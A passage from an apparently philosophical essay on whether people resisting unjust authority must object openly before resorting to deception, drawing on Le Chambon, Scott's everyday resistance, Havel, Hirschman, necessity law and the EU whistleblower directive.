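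In August 1942 the village made its position plain. Yad Vashem's *The Village of Le Chambon-sur-Lignon* recounts that Trocmé put his views forcefully to Georges Lamirand, a visiting Vichy minister. A delegation of 30 senior students also presented a formal protest about the treatment of Jews, according to *Le Chambon sur Lignon*, an account of the rescue. Trocmé then preached against the previous month's mass arrest of Jews in Paris. When the local prefect asked him to stop helping Jews, he replied, in the Jewish Virtual Library's version, "We do not know what a Jew is. We only recognize human beings."

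This is very close to what Fichte recommends. But the villagers didn't rely on it to protect the refugees. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, help that had been legal became covert once the round-ups began that month. People hid refugees during police searches, produced false identity papers, birth certificates and ration cards, and smuggled groups to the Swiss border by night. The museum estimates that people in the area helped 5,000 refugees, 3,500 of them Jews. Such totals are uncertain because rescuers kept few records of who was where.

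Gendarmes arrived to search the village several days after Trocmé spoke to the minister. His speech may have prompted the search, but this is hard to establish because, as Yad Vashem notes, the authorities already suspected what was happening, and police were beginning to round up Jews elsewhere. The French authorities arrested Trocmé early in 1943 and released him after five weeks, although he refused to sign a promise to obey all Vichy laws. He then went into hiding.

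The villagers of Le Chambon were open about what they believed and what they would not do, but secretive about where the refugees were. The police could learn little about any particular farmhouse from these refusals, because so many people were refusing. Openness may also have encouraged other villagers to help. But a forged identity card could get a refugee past a checkpoint when a refusal could not. Le Chambon is good evidence that open refusal and deception can work together, but not that refusal makes deception unnecessary.

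A protest in Berlin may look like better evidence for Fichte. In late February 1943 the Gestapo arrested thousands of the Jews still living in the city. It held about 2,000 of them, mostly men married to non-Jewish women, in a building on Rosenstrasse. Their wives and other relatives gathered outside for about a week and demanded their release. The Gestapo released nearly all of the prisoners.

Historians disagree about why the prisoners were released. Nathan Stoltzfus credits the protest, arguing that the regime feared unrest in the capital soon after its defeat at Stalingrad. Wolf Gruner argues that the Gestapo had not planned to deport these prisoners at that point. He says officials were checking their status and choosing some of them to replace staff of Jewish organisations who were about to be deported, so most would have gone free anyway.

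If Stoltzfus is right, people without weapons or lies made one of the most violent governments in history back down. That would be a serious reply to anyone who dismisses open resistance as naive. But the Gestapo already had the wives' husbands, so the wives could seek publicity without giving anything away. The regime was also reluctant to use violence against non-Jewish German women in public. A family hiding Jews in the attic had neither advantage, and a crowd outside its house would have been a disaster. Even on the most favourable reading, Rosenstrasse supports open protest only on behalf of people the authorities already hold, and offers little guidance about people they are still looking for.

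### How much harm to accept

A resister who prefers refusal to a lie may pay for that choice, and so may the person in hiding. Lazar's comparison can show how much the lie would have to weigh to justify such a price. Write *L* for the weight of the lie as a fraction of the victim's death, and count the friend's own death as equally bad. Let *v* be the amount by which lying, instead of refusing, raises the victim's chance of survival, and *s* the amount by which it raises the friend's. The lie passes against refusal if

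*L* ≤ *v* + *s*.

Suppose refusing gives the victim a 50% chance of surviving and the friend an 80% chance, while lying gives them 80% and 95%. Lying then raises the victim's chance by *v* = 0.30 and the friend's by *s* = 0.15, so the lie passes unless deceiving a murderer is more than 0.45 times as bad as the death of an innocent person. Fichte might want to leave out *s*, since he thinks the friend should not be swayed by his own danger. But he also holds that the two lives have equal value and that the friend has a duty to preserve both. Even without *s*, the limit is 0.30.

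Requiring the friend to refuse rather than lie is more reasonable when refusing does not harm the victim. Suppose the hidden man has already escaped through a back window, but the murderer will beat the friend if he refuses to answer, and a lie would prevent this. McMahan's cases suggest that a defender must accept a small injury to spare an attacker a much greater one. But a false belief about where somebody is hiding is not much worse than a beating. Someone who agrees with Mahon that deception is a grave wrong might still ask the friend to accept a bruise, but it is hard to see why he should accept broken bones.

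He may choose to accept them anyway. Some people would rather suffer than lie to a man they despise, and Fichte's remarks about courage explain why others admire them. But the friend can make that choice only for himself. When a correspondent asked Gandhi whether to tell a lie that might save someone's life, Gandhi answered in *Tell the truth* that one must tell the truth, where it is relevant, at any cost. He did not say who should suffer the consequences. A critic writing for Scroll.in, an Indian news site, applies Gandhi's principle to a doctor in a German hospital where a Jewish activist is hiding. The doctor would have to give the activist up, knowing that this would lead to the activist's death.

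Gandhi might reply that the activist should be willing to suffer too, as he recommended voluntary suffering to the Jews of Germany in 1938. But suffering is voluntary only if the sufferer chooses it. If the activist asks the doctor not to lie for him, the doctor may respect his wishes. Without such a request, the doctor is sacrificing another man's life by refusing to lie, just to stay honest himself. Refusing to answer is better than pointing to the hiding place, but if the refusal will predictably lead to a search, the activist still suffers most of the harm.

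A more moderate tradition puts refusal first without ruling out lying. *Concept of Pancasila in Indian Thought* describes what classical Indian texts advise when pursuers question someone about the man they are after. The person questioned should first evade the question, since one need not answer an unjust one. If that fails, he should pretend to be mad, and if that fails too, he should lie. In the epic *Mahabharata*, Krishna likewise advises staying silent if that is enough, and lying to save the person if silence would cause harm. Pretending to be mad is a form of deception, so these texts rank lying below both silence and misleading conduct.

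This order is sensible as a ranking, but it can be dangerous to follow step by step. If a friend first refuses to answer, he suggests that he has something to hide, and the murderer probably won't believe a later "he isn't here." If he lies first and isn't believed, he can still refuse or fight. Similarly, if the clerk refuses to prepare the list on Monday and hands one in on Tuesday, a superior will check every name. Putting refusal first therefore has to mean preferring it only when it would protect people about as well as a lie. The clerk's refusal would protect them less well, and the people facing deportation have not agreed to give up the better protection so that the clerk can avoid lying.

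## The view that concealment suits people who cannot safely object

The registry clerk can refuse openly and still expect to go home that evening. If one of the 20 people on the list went to the ministry to object, officials could detain him, so advice to refuse before deceiving is of little use to him. Several writers on slavery, peasant life and military occupation think that people in his position reasonably rely on hiding and pretending, because openness is not a mild means for people who may not survive it.

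### Resistance in a Malaysian village

In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), the American political scientist James Scott describes a rice-farming village of 70 households in Malaysia, where he did 14 months of fieldwork between 1978 and 1980. He called it Sedaka to protect its residents. Combine harvesters had arrived in 1976 and eliminated two-thirds of the paid work open to smallholders and landless labourers.

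Scott had studied peasant rebellions. He came to think that they were rare, that governments usually crushed them, and that scholars who focused on them missed most of what peasants did to defend themselves. He called these other acts *everyday resistance*, which includes foot-dragging (working slowly on purpose), pilfering, feigned ignorance and false compliance. Such acts need little planning and avoid direct confrontation.

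Villagers in Sedaka used similar methods against the Islamic tithe, a tax of a tenth of the harvest that the provincial authorities took over in 1960. Scott explains in *Everyday Forms of Resistance* (1989) that some farmers never registered their land. Others declared less land than they farmed, then delivered less rice than even the false declaration required. The rice they handed over was often damp, sprouting, or mixed with straw and stones. There were no riots, demonstrations or petitions, yet in Scott's local sample the state received less than a fifth of what the law demanded, or under 2% of the crop.

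The farmers had motives beyond greed. Businessmen, officials and non-farming landlords all escaped the tithe, and none of the rice came back to the village to help the poor. Most villagers kept giving rice voluntarily to poor relatives, neighbours and religious teachers.

But the farmers who cheated on the tithe are an imperfect example of people who can't safely object. Scott thinks the government could have collected more by prosecuting thousands of them, and that it held back because the ruling party needed their votes. A petition might therefore have been fairly safe. The farmers had no reason to petition, since cheating already worked.

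### Deference onstage, contempt offstage

Objecting to a rich neighbour was riskier. Poor villagers depended on landowners for work, for gifts of rice after the harvest, and for help when they were ill. They addressed Scott's landlord, Haji Kadir, by a respectful title, but behind his back they called him "Kadir Ceti", after a caste of moneylenders, because he had taken over land from people who couldn't repay him. One season a poor neighbour called Hamzah worked for Haji Kadir more than for anyone else but got no gift of rice. He complained to Scott but stayed polite in public, which protected his good name and the jobs that came with it.

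Scott calls behaviour in front of the powerful *onstage* and behaviour among equals *offstage*. Subordinates' offstage talk, their *hidden transcript*, often contradicts what they say to their superiors. An observer who hears only what they say onstage may conclude that they accept their position.

Villagers sometimes let a little contempt show. They might go to a rich man's feast but leave right after eating, or bring a gift slightly smaller than custom required. Scott compares them to a pedestrian who lifts his knees higher when a car is waiting, so that he seems to hurry without crossing any faster.

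These acts are not equally deceptive. Hamzah merely conceals his anger when he keeps quiet about it. If he greets Haji Kadir with a respect he doesn't feel, he deceives him, but only about his own opinion, which Haji Kadir seems to have no right to know. A farmer who underreports his land lies about a fact that officials need to collect a tax, so he needs a better excuse, such as the tax being unjust.

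Scott's list of everyday resistance also includes arson, anonymous threats and secret murder, so a hidden act can still do terrible harm. Hidden acts can also hurt the wrong people. In the 1830s, Prussian peasants who couldn't live on their wages poached wood and game, and cared little whether they took it from their own employer or someone else. Anyone who defends concealment still has to ask how much harm each hidden act does and who suffers it.

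### Dissimulation under Jim Crow

Demetris Tillyris, in *Dirty Hands as a 'Weapon of the Weak'* (2023), applies Scott's account to the American South under Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation that followed slavery. Tillyris argues that Black citizens had the rights to vote and protest mainly in law, not in practice. This answers the possible objection that, because the South was part of a democracy, they should have used those rights instead of deceiving anyone. Officials used literacy tests and poll taxes to keep Black people from voting, the authorities met protests with violence, and people could lose their jobs for speaking up.

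He distinguishes two kinds of hidden resistance. In *anonymous* resistance, the act may be visible, but nobody can tell who did it. Miners in Birmingham, Alabama, took coal home for their ovens. Tobacco workers in North Carolina rigged the factory clock, and others sabotaged their work when employers tried to speed it up. In *coded* resistance, everyone can see who is speaking, but only some listeners understand the message. "Wade in the Water" was a song about baptism and also a call to cross the river to freedom. In the civil rights era, the Birmingham disc jockey Shelley Stewart announced a "big party" when a demonstration was coming. He told listeners to bring a toothbrush, because they might spend the night in jail, and warned of traffic jams on roads that the police had blocked.

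Stewart's broadcasts complicate the choice between openness and deception because the protest used both. The march was public, and the marchers were willing to go to jail. Only the notice was in code, because police who understood it could have stopped the march.

Tillyris presents these acts as a case of *dirty hands*, the idea that people in politics must sometimes do wrong to do right. Philosophers usually apply the idea to leaders who face a rare and terrible choice, but Tillyris thinks people without power face such choices every day. He calls dissimulation a "lesser" vice and treats it as part of resistance, because working slowly or singing a coded song would fail if the person doing it did not also seem obedient.

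Tillyris considers everyday resistance a vice because it violates two natural duties, which people owe each other as human beings. A worker who deceives an abusive employer expresses contempt for the employer, which breaches the duty of mutual respect, and helps to keep an unjust system going, which breaches the duty of justice. Tillyris is answering the view that the worker does nothing wrong because people owe no civic duties to a society that oppresses them.

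The first charge is weak, because a maid who smiles at an employer while privately despising him for cheating her doesn't deny that he is a person. The second is more serious, because other oppressed people may suffer for her pretence. Scott cites a study of indentured low-caste servants in India who worked carelessly and feigned incompetence. Their masters could do little about this, but it confirmed what they already believed about low castes. A servant who played stupid to get through the day made it slightly harder for the next one to be taken seriously. The moral objection to such deception rests mostly on its effect on fellow victims, and hardly at all on any wrong to the master.

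### Helping people escape from slavery

Candice Delmas defends secrecy. Her book *A Duty to Resist* (2018) discusses people who helped slaves escape to the free states or to Canada, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They had to act covertly and evade the law. Delmas thinks that such "uncivil" disobedience can be justified and even a duty. In *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018), the philosopher Chris Bertram takes from her the point that many acts of resistance have to be covert to be effective.

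Delmas reaches the duty by turning familiar arguments for obeying the law against unjust laws. One starts from the Samaritan duty to help people in grave danger when we can do so without an unreasonable burden. Some philosophers argue that we should obey the state because obedience helps it rescue everyone from the dangers of life without government. But if that is why we should obey, a law that forbids rescuing someone weakens our reason to obey it. Bertram applies this to laws against helping migrants in the Arizona desert or the Mediterranean.

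Her argument supports breaking the law in secret, which often involves lying. A farmer in Ohio who hid a fugitive in his barn might have to lie to a slave-catcher. Unlike the fugitive, he could usually speak against slavery without losing his freedom, even at a public meeting on the same day he lied. His secrecy protected the fugitive more than it protected him.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, made a similar point in his 1845 *Narrative*. He complained that some helpers talked so openly about the underground railroad, the network that moved fugitives north, that they had turned it into an "upperground railroad". He admired their courage, but slaveholders also heard this talk and could use it to catch the next person who ran.

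### Interviews in the Occupied Palestinian Territories

Scott and Tillyris rely largely on fieldwork in one village and on historical records. For *Exit, Voice, Loyalty … or Deliberate Obstruction?* (2021), Stephanie Dornschneider asked people living under occupation how they responded to it. In the summer of 2017 she approached more than 100 Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, and 32 agreed to an interview. She read each interview line by line, marking first the experiences of oppression and then the responses to them. She used the interviewees' own vocabulary to decide which responses counted as resistance, and sorted them into four forms.

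| Form | What it involves | Example | Interviewees who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Telling other Palestinians or outsiders about the occupation | Telling journalists and diplomats about the loss of family land | 13 |
| Persevering | Carrying on with ordinary life despite pressure to leave | Staying in Jerusalem | 25 |
| Eschewing | Avoiding confrontation and contact with the authorities | Paying a fine one believes to be baseless | 23 |
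| Coping | Limiting the distress that the occupation causes | Exercising, travelling or making art | 16 |

Most interviewees described more than one form of resistance. Many thought open protest was useless or too dangerous. One former prisoner feared that the soldiers would kill his sister if he acted against them. Another interviewee ordered soldiers out of her family's house and would not move when one threatened to shoot. She said he then fired and the bullet grazed her face.

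The interviews are good evidence that people who seem passive may have considered protest and decided against it. They are weaker evidence for deception, because hardly any of these acts involves a lie. Someone who signals is telling the truth, but to people other than the authorities. So even under an occupation, people may have many ways to resist without objecting to those in charge or deceiving them.

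Some of what Dornschneider counted as resistance also stretches the term. A woman who goes to the gym to relieve stress may be protecting herself from the effects of the occupation, but she is less clearly obstructing it. Dornschneider accepts that only further research could show how effective the four forms are. Her sample was small and not random, so we can't tell from her counts how common each form is among Palestinians in general.

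### Who pays for an objection

Objecting is harmful when it is likely to bring severe punishment, and the harm falls on the weaker party, who has usually done nothing to deserve it. Writers on self-defence can miss this if they treat an objection as harmless because it does nothing to the person who hears it. The woman who ordered the soldiers out of her house did them no harm, but she nearly died. Such harm to the speaker should count heavily on any measure that gives more weight to harm suffered by the innocent.

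In an invented case, a farmer faces a wrongful levy of rice, and paying it for ten years would be as bad for him as one year of wrongful imprisonment. If he objects openly, he has a 2% chance of getting the levy abolished and a 50% chance of going to prison for five years. If he hides rice and lies about his harvest, he avoids 80% of the levy and has a 10% chance of the same prison sentence.

Objecting therefore relieves him of only 0.02 years' worth of hardship and leads to an average of 2.5 years in prison. Hiding the rice relieves him of 0.8 years' worth of hardship and leads to an average of 0.5 years in prison. Not counting the lies, hiding is better by 2.78 years. With two harvests a year, he has to tell the tax collector 20 lies over the decade, so objecting would become the less harmful choice only if each lie were as bad as about seven weeks of wrongful imprisonment.

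The farmer may still choose to object, but nobody else can say that objecting was the milder means that made his lies unnecessary. He is also less free to take the risk when his family would be punished for it, as the man who feared for his sister understood.

This reasoning applies only to people who lack a safe way to object. Scott notes that landowners facing land reform also use everyday resistance, such as dividing their titles among several owners, changing their crops and bribing officials. They too are weaker than the state, but they can usually hire lawyers and lobby ministers, so they can't defend their deceptions by saying they had no other way to be heard.

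### Boxill on self-respect

In *Self-Respect and Protest* (1976), the philosopher Bernard Boxill gave a reason to protest openly even when it achieves nothing. A person who cares about self-respect wants to know that he has it, and needs evidence of it. If he pretends to be servile so well that nobody can see through it, he behaves exactly as he would if he really were servile. After some years he may no longer be sure that he is pretending. Open protest gives him proof of his self-respect.

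Concealment can be a burden to the people who practise it. Scott could leave Sedaka whenever he liked, yet he found it an enormous psychological burden to keep from saying what he thought. Tillyris quotes the Black sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who thought that living a double life tempts the mind "to pretense or revolt, to hypocrisy or radicalism".

One reply is that a pretender isn't servile. Thomas Hill holds in *Self-respect reconsidered* (2012) that one way to lack self-respect is to be unaware of one's equal rights or to value them too little. Hamzah knows that Haji Kadir has treated him badly, and he minds it. But this doesn't answer Boxill, who asks how the pretender can be *sure* of his own attitude after years of bowing.

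A better reply is that evidence can be private. A farmer who hides rice under the floor has proof that he hasn't submitted, even though the tax collector never sees it. In *Self-Respect & The Obligation to Resist Oppression*, Kordell Dixon agrees with Boxill that resisting only in the mind gives a person no evidence that he values himself properly, and concludes that he must resist physically. But Dixon counts as resistance any action or inaction that conflicts with the existing relation between the powerful and the disadvantaged, so hiding rice seems to qualify.

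Boxill could answer that hiding the rice is little evidence of self-respect, because a hungry man with none might hide it too. Scott accepts that everyday resisters usually have mixed motives. But if the farmer tells his neighbours offstage that the levy is robbery, and they agree, he has witnesses to what he thinks. Tillyris likewise regards the songs and stories people shared under Jim Crow as a source of pride and dignity.

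Boxill's argument is therefore strongest against someone who pretends all the time, never resists in secret and confides in nobody. Such a person may well need to protest to be certain of their self-respect, but they have other needs too. An enslaved woman who defied an overseer for this reason might see her children sold. The review of Delmas's book suggests that oppressed people more clearly have a right to resist than a duty to, partly because they bear most of the risk. If so, Boxill has given them a good reason to protest, but they may set it aside.

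### Havel's greengrocer

Václav Havel, a Czech playwright who later became president, worried about what pretence does to everyone else. In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), he imagines a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia who puts a sign in his window reading "Workers of the world, unite!" He doesn't care about the slogan, but displays it because he always has and could get into trouble if he didn't.

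Havel argues that the regime needs the greengrocer only to behave as if he believes the slogan, because a street full of such signs shows each person that everyone else is conforming and that he had better conform too. The greengrocer is both a victim of this pressure and a source of it. If he takes the sign down, he will lose his position as manager and his children may not get into university, but he will have shown his neighbours that it is possible to refuse.

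Scott concedes much of this. He writes that each public act of compliance affirms the established order, so everyday resistance leaves the powerful in command of the public stage. Tillyris agrees that people who act out deference help make their own subordination look natural.

Still, the farmers of Sedaka are polite to the tithe collector to protect the rice they keep at home, whereas the greengrocer's sign hides nothing and helps nobody escape. If he were hiding a fugitive in the cellar, the sign would help him avoid suspicion, and few people would accuse him of propping up the regime. Havel's criticism applies best to people who conform only for a quiet life, but it also gives others a reason to check that their pretence still protects something.

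The harm done by outward conformity also depends on what people know about each other. In Sedaka the poor constantly told stories about Haji Kadir, so they knew what their neighbours thought of him, and their public politeness misled him much more than it misled them. Where people fear informers and don't dare to talk even in private, the signs in the windows may be their only evidence of what others think. Each act of conformity then does more harm, but refusing is also likely to be most dangerous in such places.

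### Whether hidden acts change anything

Some critics regard everyday resistance as too trivial to matter, because the acts are unorganised, the people who commit them mostly want something for themselves, and the system survives. Scott attributes roughly this view to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Eugene Genovese.

Scott replies that small acts add up. By one estimate he cites, 250,000 white Southerners deserted the Confederate army or avoided conscription during the American Civil War, which helped defeat it. In the early 1950s, Hungarian farmers concealed land from the state, removing about 1.3 million acres from the records by 1954. In China, peasants underreported their land and harvests for nearly two decades, and Scott argues that this helped force the market reforms that began in 1978.

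These cases show that hidden acts can have large effects, but not that concealment is reliable or safe. Desertion, for one thing, is closer to exit than to deception. Hungary had sent more than a fifth of its village population to prisons or internment camps by 1953. When Soviet peasants hid and destroyed grain at the end of the 1920s, Stalin responded by forcing them onto collective farms, and at least ten million people died in the deportations, executions and famine that followed. Hidden resistance succeeded where crushing it would have harmed rulers too much, or where they did not want to crush it.

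Scott himself warned against romanticising the weapons of the weak. He thought they would usually have only a marginal effect on exploitation, and he expected the poor of Sedaka to lose in the end.

A means of resistance can be worth using even if it never removes anyone from power. A family can eat the rice it hides. For enslaved people in the American South, the main alternative was often revolt, which Scott says invariably ended in death. Slow work and feigned ignorance did not end slavery, but they made some people's lives more bearable, with far less harm than revolt.

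Hidden resistance can also prepare people for open resistance. Scott observes that the French peasants who burned their lords' châteaux in 1789 were presumably not loyal to those lords in 1788, and that they acted openly when they thought they could get away with it. Pretending is harder to excuse once objecting becomes safer. When so many people are marching that the police can't punish them all, someone who stays at home and keeps up the act can no longer say that objecting is too dangerous.

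## Whether a person must object before concealing

Unlike the farmer, the registry clerk can object fairly safely, and many people would conclude that the clerk has to do so before handing in a false list. Objecting is milder than lying, and it might work. But by objecting, the clerk also shows the ministry whom to watch, and may lose the chance to deceive anyone afterwards.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

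The terms *voice* and *exit* come from Hirschman's 1970 book on how people respond when an organisation gets worse. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, he notes that people who use voice stay on as members or customers in the hope of improving things. Loyalty, or attachment, makes people slower to leave and so more inclined to complain.

Leaving is impersonal, since a shopper who switches brands never has to tell the old firm why. First Things' *Exit and Voice* quotes Hirschman's remark that voice can range from "faint grumbling to violent protest" and means stating one's criticism instead of casting a secret vote in a supermarket. A firm can learn more from a complaint than from a fall in sales, but it also learns who is complaining.

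Voice works when a complaint reaches someone who has the power to change things and a reason to do so. The complaint may persuade them, or they may fear what will happen if nothing changes. Hirschman thought that a credible threat to leave can give complaints more force. The clerk has little of this leverage because the ministry could find a replacement within a week. In a later article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman notes that complaining typically takes time, effort and perhaps money, while people who feel no loyalty can generally leave without spending any of these.

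Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* calls it a sign of oppression when people can neither leave nor speak. The clerk can do both, and so has less excuse for turning straight to deception. But a clerk who stays, says nothing and hands in a false list looks loyal, and the deception depends on that. Hirschman's framework helps to explain why the clerk would lose this appearance of loyalty by objecting. Whether the clerk must object first anyway depends on what "last resort" means.

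### Three readings of last resort

People use the phrase in at least three ways, which make very different demands on the clerk.

| Reading | When a graver means is allowed | What the clerk must do before lying |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | The person has tried every milder means, and all have failed | Object to a superior, appeal to the minister and the courts, and refuse openly |
| Reasonable attempt | The person has tried every milder means that it is reasonable to expect someone to try | Object to any superior who might plausibly listen |
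| Comparative | The person judges, on good evidence, that no milder means is likely to do as well | Compare a 5% chance from objecting with a 70% chance from the false list |

Nobody could satisfy the exhaustive reading. A government can always propose another round of talks before going to war, and the clerk can always write another letter. Some milder means also rule out others. A clerk who has resigned can't refuse to prepare the list, because nobody will ask them to.

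The comparative reading is close to Lazar's account of necessity, on which the clerk doesn't have to try anything that would predictably do much worse. Its weakness is that it relies on the clerk's own forecast. Telling a superior that an order is wrong is unpleasant, and a clerk who wants to avoid the conversation can easily decide it would be pointless.

Requiring a reasonable attempt guards against this, because the clerk has to find out what the superior says. But the result then depends on what counts as reasonable. If the clerk can't reasonably be expected to make an attempt that would ruin the 20 people's best chance, this reading will often permit the same things as the comparative one. Otherwise, the clerk may have to give up the false list to make an objection that will almost certainly fail.

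### Why objecting should normally come first

The best reason to object first is that the objector may be wrong. Suppose the clerk receives a list of 20 people under the heading "for removal" and assumes that the ministry is going to deport them. In fact they have moved abroad, and the ministry only wants to remove them from the electoral roll. A superior could clear this up in a minute. If the clerk hands in a false list instead of objecting, nobody will correct the mistake, because nobody will know about it.

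The superior may also be wrong and willing to change the order. Perhaps someone copied the names from an old file, or a court has since given these people the right to stay. If the superior withdraws the order, the clerk saves the 20 without lying. Withdrawing it may also save the people who would have been on next month's list, whereas a false list leaves the policy in place.

EU lawmakers relied on a similar argument when they wrote rules to protect whistleblowers. The preamble (Council of the European Union, 2019) describes reporting inside an organisation as the best way to reach people who can deal with a problem early, and adds that most whistleblowers already report internally. This suggests that most of them already do what a rule in favour of speaking up first would require, though it doesn't show how often internal reporting succeeds.

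Finally, objecting does not harm the superior. A superior who would have withdrawn the order if asked can fairly resent being lied to instead, and has much more reason to complain than one who would have gone ahead regardless.

These are good reasons for a presumption in favour of voice, but they don't all require objecting to the person who gave the order. A clerk who is unsure of the law can look it up, or ask a lawyer a general question without mentioning the list. People who doubt their own judgement have reason to check it, but the superior may be the least reliable person to ask.

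### What an objection gives away

An objection, like an open refusal, can lead the ministry to punish the clerk and to check any list the clerk hands in. An anonymous letter reduces the risk of punishment but not of checking, since the ministry may respond by examining every list that leaves the registry. If only three clerks knew about the order, the ministry may still identify the author.

The clerk should therefore compare whole plans and not just single steps. Let *v* be the chance that an objection works, *c* the chance that the false list works if the clerk has said nothing, and *r* the chance that it still works after a failed objection. Objecting first and lying only if that fails gives the 20 at least as good a chance as lying immediately only if

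*v* + (1 − *v*) × *r* ≥ *c*.

With the earlier figures, *v* is 5% and *c* is 70%, so *r* must be at least 68%. Objecting can therefore reduce the false list's chance of success by no more than about two percentage points. If the superior instead starts checking names and that chance falls to 20%, objecting first has a 24% chance of saving everyone and saves 4.8 people in expectation, compared with 14 for lying immediately.

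Objecting first has a 5% chance of making the lie unnecessary, but that chance makes up for the 9.2 people lost only if the lie is at least as bad as 184 wrongful deportations. If the lie were that bad, open refusal would be better, because the false list beats open refusal only when the lie is no worse than ten wrongful deportations. So with these figures, objecting and then lying is never the clerk's best plan.

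The answer changes if the superior is sympathetic. Suppose an objection has a 65% chance of working, and a failed one still leaves the false list a 20% chance. Objecting first then has a 72% chance of saving the 20 people. The clerk must object first, because this is better than the chance from lying immediately and the clerk will probably never have to lie. If the objection has only a 50% chance of working, objecting first saves two fewer people in expectation than lying immediately, but it halves the chance of having to lie. The clerk then has to object first only if the lie is worse than four wrongful deportations.

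### Whether a step that removes later options can be required

It usually makes sense to try milder means first because harsher ones remain available if they fail. A householder can shout at a burglar and still reach for a stick. But if objecting would end the clerk's chance to use the false list, the clerk has to choose between them. Anyone who argues that deception must be a last resort then has to explain why the clerk should accept the worse odds that come with objecting, not just show that objecting is milder.

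A defender of the requirement might answer that an official's position matters. Registries would be useless if every clerk falsified the records behind orders they disliked, so perhaps clerks should raise their doubts openly even when this is less effective. This argument is serious when the order is debatable, because the clerk may be mistaken and the ministry has a better claim to decide. It is much weaker when the order is plainly wrongful and other people will suffer if the objection fails.

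Sometimes the clerk can test the superior without revealing much. An objection can start mildly, so the clerk might ask whether anyone has checked the names against recent court decisions. Clerks ask such questions all the time. If the superior looks worried, a real objection may be worth making. If the superior says that checking is not the clerk's job, the clerk has learned that objecting may not work, probably without attracting attention. A reasonable person would often try this even if a formal protest would be reckless.

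The clerk can also learn from how the ministry responded to others' objections. If it ignored three colleagues who objected to earlier lists, the clerk would learn little from making a fourth objection, so requiring one would serve little purpose.

### Three rules about trying milder means

Rawls's theory of civil disobedience includes a version of last resort. He thinks people should normally disobey only after they have made the usual political appeals in good faith and the majority has rejected them. But he doesn't require them to exhaust every legal means, because in a free country people can always appeal again. It is enough if past appeals suggest that the majority won't change its mind. He also allows exceptions in extreme cases. If a legislature banned the religion of a weak minority, he would not expect the minority to begin with ordinary political opposition.

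This is roughly the reasonable-attempt reading, and it suits the protesters Rawls had in mind. A person who has signed a petition can still join a march. Rawls's protesters act publicly, so they lose little if the authorities already know their views, but someone who intends to deceive the authorities may lose everything if her views are known. Rawls's condition is therefore much more demanding when applied to concealment, and his reasons for it don't show that a secret resister should take the extra risk.

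Criminal courts apply a stricter test to people who break the law to escape something worse. *United States v. Bailey* (1980) concerned four men who escaped from the District of Columbia jail. At trial, some of them described beatings and death threats from guards, and fires that guards left burning as smoke filled the cellblock. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a defence of duress or necessity fails if the person had "a reasonable, legal alternative to violating the law". A prisoner must show that, given how imminent the threat was, escape was the only reasonable alternative. In a footnote, the Court cites a California decision that prisoners must use administrative or judicial channels to remedy such conditions.

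The Court never decided whether these men were justified in leaving. They lost because they had not shown a genuine effort to surrender once the danger had passed. One of them testified that he had phoned the FBI three times, but the agent on his case said he had never heard of any call.

Other statements of the rule are just as demanding. Schwartz, in the University of Chicago Law Review, quotes a version of the necessity defence that requires defendants to have had no legal alternatives. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defenses -- Duress*, courts in escape cases deny a defence even to a prisoner who faces an immediate threat of death, if he had a "reasonable and viable alternative".

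The answer again depends on which alternatives count. The Court quotes a legal handbook that describes a reasonable alternative as a chance to avoid both the crime and the threatened harm. A prisoner whose complaint would go straight to the guards who beat him may be able to avoid the crime but not the harm. Similarly, the clerk can stay honest by objecting but will almost certainly not prevent the deportations. Under the handbook's description, being able to object doesn't rule out the false list, although a court might disagree.

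Courts also have a reason to demand actual attempts that a person deciding what to do doesn't have. A judge can't see what a prisoner believed, and nearly every escaper will say that complaining was hopeless, so an earlier complaint is evidence that he is telling the truth. The clerk doesn't need such evidence to know what the superior is like, though it would help if the clerk later had to explain the false list.

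The EU's whistleblower law comes closest to the clerk's problem, because it deals with people who learn of wrongdoing at work. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires member states to encourage people to report internally before going to an outside authority, but only where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. Even then, people who go straight to the outside authority keep their legal protection.

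Going public has stricter conditions. A person must generally have reported to an outside authority first and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. But people can skip this step if they reasonably believe the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public, for example because the damage would be irreversible. They can also skip it if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, as when someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is itself involved.

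A sensible compromise between the readings is that the requirement to try milder channels becomes stronger as the step becomes more drastic, and lapses when trying them would defeat the purpose. One reason to prefer internal reports is that public disclosure may unjustifiably damage someone's reputation (Council of the European Union, 2019). The Council also recognises the problem of alerting a wrongdoer, saying in the preamble that people can't reasonably expect internal channels to work if the person ultimately responsible is involved in the breach, or if someone might conceal the evidence.

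The exceptions fit the clerk's situation well. The ministry's leaders ordered the deportations, the damage may be irreversible, and the 20 could be gone long before three months are up. But the directive only covers the choice between ways of speaking up. It protects reports of breaches of EU law in areas such as procurement, food safety and data protection, and it requires penalties for those who knowingly report false information. Applied to the clerk, its reasoning most directly implies that the clerk may go over the superior's head without warning the superior first. Going to a court that could stop the deportations would be a much better alternative to lying than talking to the superior again.

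Legal protection may not persuade a clerk to speak. The directive requires states to keep whistleblowers' identities confidential and to forbid retaliation, and an employer who punishes someone for any reason after they have reported must prove that the reason was a good one unrelated to the report. But Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) finds that although all 27 member states have passed laws to implement it, none fully complies. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* also finds major gaps in practice in the countries it examined. Whether it is reasonable to expect someone to object depends on how the authorities treat objectors, regardless of the protections in law.

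### Doctors who deceive insurers

American doctors face a much milder version of the clerk's choice. When an insurer refuses to pay for treatment a doctor thinks necessary, the doctor can accept the refusal, appeal it, or misrepresent the patient's condition so the insurer will pay.

In 2002 the physician Rachel Werner and colleagues published an experiment on this choice. They sent a random sample of 1,617 US physicians a questionnaire describing patients whose insurers had restricted their care. The descriptions varied in how long an appeal would take, how likely it was to succeed and how severe the patient's condition was. Of the physicians who responded, 77% said they would appeal, 12% would accept the restriction and 11% would misrepresent the facts.

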